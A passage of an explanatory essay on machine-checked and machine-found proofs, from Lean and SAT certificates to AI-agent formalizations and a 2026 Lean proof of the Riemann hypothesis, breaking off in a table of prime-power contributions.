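# Will some branches of mathematics become accessible only through machines?

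## Proofs that people read and proofs that machines check

Mathematicians accept a statement as true once somebody has proved it. For most of the subject's history, people wrote the proofs and other people read them. Computers now search for proofs too, and they check proofs that no person has gone through, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came out in November 2026 as 17 million lines of code. Some mathematicians expect people to absorb such results in time, as they have absorbed hard proofs before. Others think parts of mathematics may become accessible only through machines.

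### Theorems and ordinary proofs

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians adopt as a starting point without proving it, such as the statement that two sets with the same members are the same set. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by the rules of logic, and a proof is an argument showing that it does. For example, it is a theorem that if n is an even number, then m × n is even for every whole number m. The proof uses the fact that n, being even, equals k + k for some whole number k. Then m × n = m × (k + k) = m × k + m × k, which is also a whole number added to itself, and so even.

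Even this proof multiplies out the bracket without justifying the step, because every reader knows the rule. Published proofs do the same on a much larger scale. The author writes for specialists, cites earlier theorems, and leaves out whatever those readers can supply.

The union-closed conjecture predicts that if a finite family of sets contains the union of any two of its sets, then some element lies in at least half of the sets. In 2021 Aaronson, Ellis and Leader proved the conjecture for one special kind of family in a single page. They showed that the sets in such a family contain, on average, at least half of the available elements, and left the reader to see why the conjecture follows. The missing argument counts all pairs made up of a set and one of its elements. Counting set by set gives at least half of the number of sets times the number of elements. Counting element by element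 must give the same total, so an element belongs, on average, to at least half of the sets, and at least one element reaches the average. *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson, 2026) writes out the whole proof for a computer, and the missing argument takes about 53 lines, more than a fifth of the code.

The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust.

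### Formal proofs

A formal proof uses a fixed logical language and justifies every step by an axiom, a definition or an earlier theorem, so it has no gaps and a program can check it. This is possible because, according to the official Lean tutorial, twentieth-century logicians showed that most if not all conventional methods of proof reduce to a small set of axioms and rules. Turning an ordinary proof into a formal one is called formalization, or autoformalization when an AI system does it.

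People do this work in a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Isabelle, Rocq and Mizar are examples, but mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013. Course notes from Imperial College London compare a proof assistant to a puzzle game in which each theorem is a level.

The tutorial *Mathematics in Lean* introduces the system with the theorem about even numbers. In Lean's current syntax it looks like this:

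```lean
example : ∀ m n : ℕ, Even n → Even (m * n) := by
  rintro m n ⟨k, hk⟩
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The first line states that for all whole numbers m and n (ℕ stands for 0, 1, 2 and so on), if n is even then m × n is even. The word `by` opens the proof. The second line names the two numbers and unpacks the assumption that n is even, which gives a number k and the fact, labelled `hk`, that n = k + k. It remains to show that m × n is some number added to itself, and the third line gives m × k as the candidate. The fourth line uses `hk` to replace n by k + k, which leaves the goal m × (k + k) = m × k + m × k. The last line calls a procedure that proves equations of this sort by the usual laws of algebra. Lean then reports that no goals remain.

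Commands such as `rw` and `ring` are called tactics. Each is a small program that builds a piece of the full proof, which is a much longer expression in Lean's basic logical language. A separate small program, the kernel, then checks that expression and accepts or rejects it. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic cannot by itself let a false theorem through. The guide *What is the kernel?* traces this design to a principle named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, which allows the search for a proof to be as complicated as anyone likes if it ends in a proof that a simple checker can handle. The check works the same way whatever the proof's origin, so a mathematician who has no confidence in an AI system can ignore how it reasoned and run the kernel on what it produced.

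The kernel cannot check whether a theorem says what its author meant to prove. As *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) points out, the kernel treats a theorem that assumes more than its source does like any other. If somebody had defined "even" wrongly, the five lines above might still pass, but they would prove something else. So people have to read the statement and the definitions even when nobody reads the proof, and how far to trust the result is disputed.

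Formal proofs would be hopelessly long if each began from the axioms, so Lean users share a library, Mathlib, whose definitions and theorems any proof can cite. People review every contribution to it. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) notes that Lean itself defines the whole numbers but not prime numbers, and that the theorem that 2 is prime belongs to Mathlib. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales writes that the library has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors.

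Review does not make Mathlib easy to read. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) mentions mathematicians who looked up their own field in the library and understood nothing, and says that Mathlib was never meant to teach. AI-written proofs can be harder still. For *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), Chen, Cummins and colleagues gave a new statement about prime numbers to AxiomProver, an AI system from the company Axiom Math. It returned a complete Lean proof of about 3,500 lines without human help. More than 1,000 of these lines prove part of the von Staudt–Clausen theorem, a classical result that the published paper simply cites. Reformatting the code was not enough to produce an article, so the team had to "digest the formal script, reconstruct the underlying ideas" and then write an explanation for people. Digestion has become a common name for simplifying, explaining and absorbing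 a proof after a person or machine has found it.

### How much longer a formal proof is

De Bruijn built Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer. He observed that translating a text into Automath made it longer by a roughly constant factor, perhaps 10 or 20, which did not grow as the translators moved deeper into a book. Freek Wiedijk's *The De Bruijn Factor* measures this as the length of the formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one, with both files compressed first so that long variable names and blank spaces do not distort the ratio. Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of arithmetic comes to 42 kilobytes in ordinary form and 155 in Automath, a factor of 3.7.

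Two other texts had factors of 3.1 and 4.1, and Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* lists further cases from 0.44 to 8.8. He suspects that values cluster around four because people choose texts that suit their system. On the Lean community's forum in 2020, Bryan Gin-ge Chen measured one Lean proof at 5,931 bytes against 1,159 for the ordinary version, a factor of about five. The proof by Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson had a factor below one, partly because they could use an existing library and good automation. A commenter on *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reported factors of around 1,000 for some AI-assisted formal proofs about Turing machines, where the bookkeeping is heavy.

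Given that spread, nobody can infer the length of an argument from the length of its formal proof. A long file may contain a long argument, the foundations that an ordinary paper would cite, or waste. Hales gives the example of an AI-written formal proof about packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which the company Math Inc. announced in March 2026. It ran to about 500,000 lines, and pruning later cut it to about 200,000. Millions of lines of Lean are therefore weak evidence that a theorem is too deep for people, though they are good evidence that nobody has read the file.

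### Three meanings of "accessible only through machines"

People who worry that mathematics will become inaccessible may have quite different situations in mind.

An unread proof is one that no person has gone through, though people perhaps could. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) compares Mathlib with four Lean libraries that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line human review. The largest, Tau Ceti, has 6.5 million lines, nearly three times as many as Mathlib. Presumably no one has read most of its proofs. Yet the median proof in each of these four libraries has only 22 to 49 tokens (words and symbols of code), compared with 18 in the proof about even numbers above. Anyone who knows some Lean and some mathematics could follow many of these proofs one at a time, but people lack the time or a reason to do so.

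A proof beyond hand checking is too long for any person or group to check without a computer, even with more time. The Kepler conjecture holds that no arrangement of equal balls in space is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Hales proved it in 1998 by reducing the infinitely many possible arrangements to a finite list of cases and ruling these out with extensive computer calculation. The formal version, about 500,000 lines, took some 20 work-years, so people certainly worked through its text, and they can explain the strategy. But no team could redo the calculations by hand, and the same is true of the four-colour theorem about maps.

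An unexplained theorem is one that mathematicians know to be true although nobody can say why. It need not involve a computer. For example, the only whole numbers greater than 1 that equal the sum of the cubes of their digits are 153, 370, 371 and 407. (For 153, the sum is 1 + 125 + 27.) The proof only requires checking every number up to 2,916, because a number with five or more digits is always larger than the sum of its digits' cubes, and for four digits that sum is at most 4 × 729 = 2,916. A person could do this by hand in a few days and still not know why these four numbers turn up. Mathematicians don't mind, because nothing else in mathematics depends on these numbers, but they would mind a great deal if a central theorem were unexplained.

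A single proof can be in all three situations at once, but each has a different remedy. Someone can read an unread proof, as the Axiom team did. A proof that people can't check by hand has to be replaced with a shorter one that they can. An unexplained theorem needs a new idea, which even a short proof may not supply.

### A theorem and a branch

All of this concerns single theorems. A branch of mathematics, such as geometry or number theory, also has shared definitions, methods that carry over from one problem to the next, open questions, and people who know all this well enough to decide what to try next. A branch can continue even when nobody can check one of its theorems by hand, as geometry has with the Kepler conjecture, which geometers still cite. For a whole branch to become inaccessible, people would have to stop understanding its definitions, its methods, and which questions are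 worth asking.

Asher and Pellegrino's figures give a rough idea of what shared methods look like in code. Mathlib's contributors mark about 1% of definitions and theorems as private, so no other file can use them. In the four AI-written libraries the share is 14 to 37%. In one of these, Atlas, 61% of the text sits in items that the rest of the library uses exactly once, against 31% in Mathlib. Much of the material exists only to reach a particular theorem. These differences may reflect the purpose and age of the libraries more than the use of AI. Mathlib has had years of reorganization, and the one-off proofs that its community keeps in a separate archive resemble the AI-written ones in packing many intermediate facts into each proof. But contributors to the archive rarely mark anything private, so purpose does not explain the difference in private items.

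### Where the views divide

Mathematicians disagree about what a proof is for. Some consider the work done when a proof assistant's kernel accepts the proof, and others only when somebody understands it. Neither view leaves the choice of problems to the software. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, remarks in the Simons Foundation article that Lean will certify 17 + 18 = 35, which is correct but uninteresting. Another question is whether a check that no person can repeat is trustworthy enough to build on.

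People also disagree about what will happen. Mathematicians can hope to replace a proof of millions of lines with a short one only if a short one exists, and some important theorems may have none. Much depends on how well people have understood what machines have found so far, and on whether AI systems can explain their proofs to people. The largest question is whether people would lose access only to single theorems or could lose access to whole branches.

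## How machines find proofs

How much of a machine's proof a person can read depends on how the machine found it. Some programs only check cases that people listed. Others search for the argument themselves. Language models, AI systems that generate text and code, now write whole proofs that can resemble a mathematician's.

### Checking a list of cases

The four-colour theorem is the result that four colours are enough to colour any map of connected countries so that countries sharing a stretch of border get different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. There are infinitely many maps, so no computer could try them all, but in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof that reduced the problem to a finite list of cases, which John Koch helped them check by computer.

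Suppose the four colour theorem is false. Then some maps need five colours, and one with the fewest countries is a minimal counterexample. Four colours are enough for every smaller map. A configuration is a small cluster of neighbouring countries. It is reducible if no minimal counterexample can contain it, and a set of configurations is unavoidable if every minimal counterexample must contain at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a minimal counterexample would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain.

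The simplest reducible configuration is a country with three neighbours. If a smallest map that needs five colours contained such a country, merging it into one of its neighbours would give a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. When the country is restored, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free for it, so the original map does not need five.

With four neighbours the argument is harder, because they may use all four colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around the country. The red neighbour forms a group with every country connected to it by a path through red and green countries only. If this group does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green throughout it turns the red neighbour green and leaves red free. If the group does include the green neighbour, a chain of red and green countries cuts the blue neighbour off from the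 yellow one, so the same swap with blue and yellow, starting from the blue neighbour, leaves blue free.

Every map has a country with five or fewer neighbours, so the theorem would follow if a country with five neighbours were reducible too. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that he had shown this, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. Later mathematicians therefore replaced the single country with five neighbours by a long list of larger clusters. According to Theorem of the Day, George David Birkhoff developed the general theory of reducibility in the early 1900s, and Heinrich Heesch's 1969 "discharging" method made it practical to search for large unavoidable sets by computer.

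Discharging gives each country a charge equal to six minus the number of its neighbours. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, which mathematicians can assume here, the charges add up to 12. Rules then move charge between neighbouring countries without changing the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. The proof goes through each way this can happen and finds a configuration from the list in every case.

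To test if a configuration is reducible, a program checks whether every colouring of the ring of countries around it either extends to the countries inside or can be turned into one that does by swaps like those above. A ring of 14 countries has about 4.8 million colourings, or about 200,000 if colourings that differ only in the names of the colours count as one. A computer can easily check this many, but doing so by hand is not feasible.

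The 1976 proof needed about two thousand configurations. *The Four Color Theorem* (2009), a post on a computer science blog, recalls that Haken could almost always see at once whether a configuration was reducible, although the computer took a long time to decide. He also said he could easily replace any that failed. So Haken understood a good deal about why the proof worked that was not in the computer's output.

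*A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) announced a simpler proof, with 633 configurations, that still needs a computer. Some of the 633 require a more complicated test than the one above. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) gives a longer list of 2,822 that all pass the plain test. Georges Gonthier wrote a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. A computer still does the checking, but Toft and Jensen point out in *Problem 2.1* that the software can check mathematical proofs in general and was not tailored to this problem.

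The full 1997 paper is only about 40 pages long, and a person can read the strategy, the discharging rules and the pictures of all 633 configurations, but nobody can go through the ring colourings. Reading the paper also doesn't tell mathematicians everything they would like to know. Robin Thomas, one of its four authors, writes of the theorem in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* that "even today it is not yet fully understood".

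### Leaving the cases to a SAT solver

A SAT (satisfiability) solver makes its own cases, whereas people designed those in the four-colour proof. Its input is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause requires at least one of several things to hold, for example "x is true or y is false". The solver either finds values that satisfy every clause or shows that there are none.

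In the early twentieth century Issai Schur studied colourings of the whole numbers in which no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour, where a and b may be equal. With two colours this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 4, by making 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue. It is impossible for 1 to 5:

| Sum | What follows |
|---|---|
| (assumption) | 1 is red |
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 must be blue |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 must be red |
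| 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 must be blue |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 cannot be red |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5 cannot be blue |

If 1 is blue instead, the same steps apply with the colours exchanged. So no colouring exists.

A solver represents this problem with five variables, one for each number, where "true" means red. The six sums with numbers up to 5 each give two clauses. For instance, 1 + 3 = 4 gives "1, 3 or 4 is red" and "1, 3 or 4 is blue". The solver assumes that 1 is red, then looks for clauses with only one option left, which must hold. This procedure, called unit propagation, produces the steps in the table.

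When the solver reaches the contradiction, it adds a new clause, "1 is not red", a step called clause learning. With this clause, unit propagation reaches a second contradiction without any assumptions, so the twelve original clauses cannot all hold. In a larger problem, the solver may make dozens of assumptions before it reaches a contradiction that only three of them caused. It traces the contradiction back to those three and learns a clause that rules out the combination, so it never explores that combination again.

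The learned clauses, written down in order, form a certificate. In the small example it has two lines, "1 is not red" and then the empty clause, which has no options and so can never be true. A separate program checks each line by assuming the opposite and running unit propagation until it finds a contradiction. Like Lean's kernel, the checker can be much simpler than the search program. The usual certificate format also permits steps that do not follow logically but cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. "Let 1 be red" is one such step, because the two colours are interchangeable.

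Hard problems also need to be split into cases. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) uses one program to split the problem into a tree of cases by fixing the values of some variables. Many copies of a second program then solve the cases in parallel. The certificate must also show that the cases together cover every possibility.

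Heule and his co-authors studied whether every whole number can be given one of two colours so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for the answer. They proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. They split the problem into a million cases and solved it in about two days on 800 processor cores. The proof certificate was almost 200 terabytes, too large to share, so they published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can regenerate it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports another check by a formally verified program, which took 2,608 days of processor time.

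Schur's problem is to find the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured, using a given number of colours, so that no a + b = c has all three numbers in the same colour. The answer is 13 with three colours and 44 with four. In *Schur Number Five*, Heule (2017) proved that it is 160 with five. A computer can find a colouring of the numbers up to 160 in less than a minute, but showing that none exists for 161 took 14 years of processor time, completed in under three days on a cluster. The solvers worked on about 10.3 million cases and derived 11 trillion logical clauses. The compressed proof certificate is about 2 petabytes. Preparing and checking it took another 36 years of processor time, and the checker had itself been formally verified.

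A person can read the problem and its translation into clauses. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) lists this translation as the one link in such proofs that cannot have a formal guarantee, but it is short, and Heule's took about a dozen lines of code. A patient person could also check the colouring up to 160, which involves only 6,400 sums. Each line in the rest of the certificate is simple, but there are 11 trillion of them. At one line per second, they would take about 350,000 years to check, and nothing in the list marks any line as important. Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

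One readable fact came out of the computation. In every permitted colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so neither colour is possible for 7,825. This accounts for the last step, but the only known explanation for why those four numbers are always coloured this way is the computation itself.

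### Deriving consequences until a contradiction appears

A SAT solver handles finitely many variables, so it can show that 161 numbers have no suitable colouring, but it cannot by itself prove a statement about every number or every algebraic system. Such statements need first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang et al., 2026) traces the main method for proving them to John Alan Robinson's 1965 resolution rule. The rule derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P or R", since P cannot be both true and false. When the statements contain variables, the program first substitutes terms for them so that the two occurrences of P match.

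Saturation provers, such as E, Vampire and SPASS, try to prove a statement by adding its negation to the axioms and deriving consequences until they reach a contradiction. If the statement follows from the axioms, a search that neglects no possibility will eventually find a contradiction; otherwise, the search may go on forever.

Here is a small case of the kind they handle. Take any system with a multiplication in which brackets can be moved freely, an element e that leaves everything unchanged, and the rule that xx = e for every x. The theorem is that the order of multiplication makes no difference, so xy = yx. A prover assumes that some particular a and b have ab ≠ ba, and among its consequences it can find these:

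```
1.  x(xy) = y       because (xx)y = ey = y
2.  x(y(xy)) = e    because (xy)(xy) = e
3.  y(xy) = x       multiply line 2 by x on the left and use line 1
4.  xy = yx         multiply line 3 by y on the left and use line 1
```

Line 4 contradicts ab ≠ ba, which completes the proof.

A real prover also derives many equations that lead nowhere, and their number grows quickly. To control this, provers rewrite complicated expressions into simpler ones according to a fixed order, and discard facts that other facts already cover. Once they reach a contradiction, they can print only the steps that led to it.

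This output is far more readable than a SAT certificate. Each line is an ordinary statement about the system, and a patient person can check it on paper. But in longer proofs the expressions may run to dozens of symbols, and the program does not mark which line contains the idea, if any does. A person can therefore be certain of a result without knowing why it holds. One example is the Robbins conjecture about the axioms of Boolean algebra, which a prover settled in 1996. Researchers in loop theory, which studies kinds of multiplication where moving the brackets can change the result, have come to depend on such provers.

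Saturation provers also fill in small steps inside larger projects. In the proof assistant Isabelle, a tool called Sledgehammer picks facts that may be relevant, passes them to outside provers and, if they find a proof, tries to rebuild it in Isabelle's own language.

### Language models and proof assistants

SAT solvers and saturation provers follow fixed rules of logic. A language model has learned from large amounts of text which words and symbols are likely to come next, so it may suggest either a step that a mathematician would think of or nonsense. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which the model explores possible steps and Lean checks them.

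In the basic version, the proof assistant displays the current goal and the model proposes a tactic. The proof assistant runs the tactic and returns either a new goal or an error message. A search program keeps the promising attempts and drops the others. If an attempt succeeds, the finished proof can go back into the model's training data without anyone having to check it.

GPT-f, an early system of this type, wrote proofs in the formal language Metamath. Jiang and colleagues note that Metamath's main library accepted 23 of its proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones. AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, wrote its proofs in Lean and trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof worked on the problems outside geometry, and a separate system called AlphaGeometry 2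 worked on the geometry. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal had they been human contestants. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language by hand.

Models then began to produce useful proofs in ordinary prose. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that several models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, and that models solved over half of the ten research-level questions in the First Proof challenge in February 2026. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about a widely used method for finding the lowest point of a function. He recalled that "it kept giving me incorrect proofs", but he fed the correct parts back to it and had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work.

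Prose like this is the easiest machine output to read, and people can learn from it. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues could follow one model's proof line by line. They found a structure in it that they had not seen before, which they used to work out how to prove a much more general result. But somebody has to check the prose, as Ryu did.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

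In 2026 companies began using teams of agents to work on formal proofs. An agent is a language model that runs for long periods, writes files, uses tools such as Lean and acts on the results. An obvious target was Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It relies on a large body of earlier research, and people expected formalizing it to take years.

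Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude completed the formalization in 11 days in August 2026. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding automatically generated code, comes from those attempts. The project succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform built with help from DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University.

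Prove2Me stores a network of statements, each linked to the others that its proof uses. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can propose simpler ones that would together imply it, and other agents can then work on these at the same time. Agents can also consult the network to see what remains to be done. Every statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse. Statements and proofs are in separate files, which saves computing time when Lean checks the work.

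Before an agent tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones early. The plan changed constantly. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, an agent discovered on the fourth day that a small result, estimated to take a few days, depended on a theorem estimated to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of an argument by Barry Mazur, but the agents finished it that evening.

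People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and occasionally commented on priorities. They wrote none of the new mathematics or the other new Lean code, though the agents adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. The proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller supporting results and about 13 million lines, roughly five times as many as Mathlib. Lean accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one in Mathlib.

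Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalize a more modern proof of the theorem, checked the code. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he reports that it takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores, and that Lean can be slow when he jumps between files. Anthropic supplied web pages that are easier to explore. Buzzard thinks the agents' formalization has taught mathematicians essentially nothing about the theorem, because the agents faithfully followed the published argument. They used a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, which readers can also use to understand the theorem.

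### The classification of finite simple groups in 24 days

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing any two in a row gives a transformation in the collection, and each one can be undone by one in the collection. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same are an example. Finite groups break down into simple groups, which do not break down further, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups, with 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its original proof covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

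In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. Engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. The people did more planning than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes the blueprint that the team gave the agents at the start, which groups statements from the published literature under 108 milestones. The finished code contains 2.05 million definitions, theorems and other items. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, and resolving the most serious of them led to a new theorem about groups.

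A smaller project had already formalized four of the theorems on which the classification rests. Han Yangmei (2026), in *AI Writes Nearly a Million Lines of Code* (in Chinese), reported that FormaTheoria, a system from a team based mainly at Tsinghua University, did this between January and August 2026. One of the four, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had earlier taken 15 people six years to formalize. FormaTheoria's 994,000 lines of code correspond to 1,037 pages of source material, or about 960 lines per page, while Axiom's code has about 2,900 lines for each page of the original proof. The source texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but here too the amount of code is a poor guide to the length of the argument.

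Nobody will read 43 million lines. People can read the final statement, the map of milestones and any single step that looks doubtful, although the final statement also depends on definitions they may not have read. The original articles are still available, and specialists who know them can explain, at least in outline, why the classification holds. Fermat's Last Theorem is in the same position. Both formal proofs are unread, but the agents had a human proof to follow, whereas a theorem that machines prove first has no such literature.

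## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis had no published human proof for a machine to follow. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. He published it as Lean code without an ordinary paper, and by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it.

### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as a sum. For a number s, raise every positive whole number to the power s, take the reciprocals and add them up:

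ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 the total is π²/6, or about 1.645. At s = 1 and below, the sum grows without limit. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains how Leonhard Euler rewrote the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. The factor for 2 gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 gives 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying all the factors gives every whole number exactly once, because every whole number is a product of primes in only one way. So the zeta function carries information about the primes, although the sum is defined without reference to them.

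Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of the square root of −1). The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the other zeros have real part ½, so they would all lie on one vertical line, the critical line, on a diagram of the complex numbers.

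For the primes, this means that the count up to any number stays close to a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000. In *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, plusbeauxjours gives the error of the usual estimate there as 130, while the hypothesis allows about 550. Checking more numbers could never prove the hypothesis. The same estimate is never below the true count for numbers up to 10¹⁹, yet mathematicians have proved that it falls below the count near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

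Many theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts their number in the hundreds, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) puts it in the thousands. A proof has also carried a $1 million prize since 2000.

Few people expected a proof soon. In August 2026 Claude raised the share of zeros proven to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. But even reaching 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because exceptions can make up 0% of an infinite collection. In Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said there was "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis itself. Just before Alpöge's announcement, forecasts on Metaculus still put a proof at about 2035, according to *Claude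 and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What Alpöge released

Alpöge posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code in 14 parts. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the archive, counts 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files. That is about seven times the size of Mathlib. Maier reports around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments, so a reader who opens a file finds no explanation of its purpose.

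One file states what the archive proves, and another completes the proof by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files. The main theorem uses Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis: if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of s is ½. Four more theorems state the same for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences with a fixed step, such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. This is a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a name mathematicians sometimes also apply to wider families of functions that the archive does not cover.

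### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

The note includes a rough timeline, compiled by Claude, covering 6 October to 16 November 2026. It starts with an OpenAI result that Alpöge connected with a method of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov.

Stepanov's method proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis that limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system, such as the remainders after division by a prime. The method builds a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero at 3 that counts twice, so the zero has multiplicity 2. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100 solutions.

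An analogue of multiplicity is hard to find for whole numbers, because mathematicians detect a repeated zero by differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and he found a similar situation in number theory. By 20 October he had settled on the sum over primes that the finished proof uses.

The work in the simplified setting led to theta lifts as a substitute for multiplicity. A theta lift turns an automorphic form with one group of symmetries into an automorphic form with another. Automorphic forms are functions with so many symmetries that a small part of the function determines the rest. Number theorists study them because their coefficients often count things. One example is the series 1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …, in which the exponents are the square numbers. In the square of this series,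 the coefficient of q⁵ is 8, the number of ways to write 5 as a sum of two squares, counting different orders and signs.

Claude proposed chaining together about √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, with each lift serving as some multiplicity. For X = 1,000,000, the chain would have about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge says this is the suggestion that would most astonish other mathematicians.

He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has not mastered large parts of the argument, including much of the theory of automorphic forms it uses. For the parts where Claude was the expert, his timeline paraphrases an AI-written summary, and he warns that some of it may make no sense.

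The proof was therefore partly a human discovery. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes reporting by Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who contrasts Alpöge's months of guiding Claude with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) calls Alpöge unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, but can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. Alpöge can explain the choice of problem and the overall plan better than the technical core, where he relied on Claude most.

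The speed also helps explain why there was no paper. Alpöge had the full result late on a Sunday night and announced it that Friday, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. He rejects the cynical reading of the timing and says he could not bear to wait any longer. He intends to write up the argument once he understands it properly.

### The argument

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a readers' guide to the code, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from that estimate.

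The estimate concerns a weighted sum over primes and their powers. Choose a limit y. Each power n of a prime p, up to y, contributes log p × (y/n − 1), where log is the natural logarithm. For y = 10 the contributions are:

| n | p | log p | 10/n − 1 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.693 | 4 | 2.773 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.099 | 2.333 | 2.563 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.693 | 1.5 | 1.040 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.609 | 1 | 1.609 |
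| 7 | 7 | 1.946 | 0.429 | 0.834 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.25 | 0.173 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.099 | 0.111 | 0.122 |

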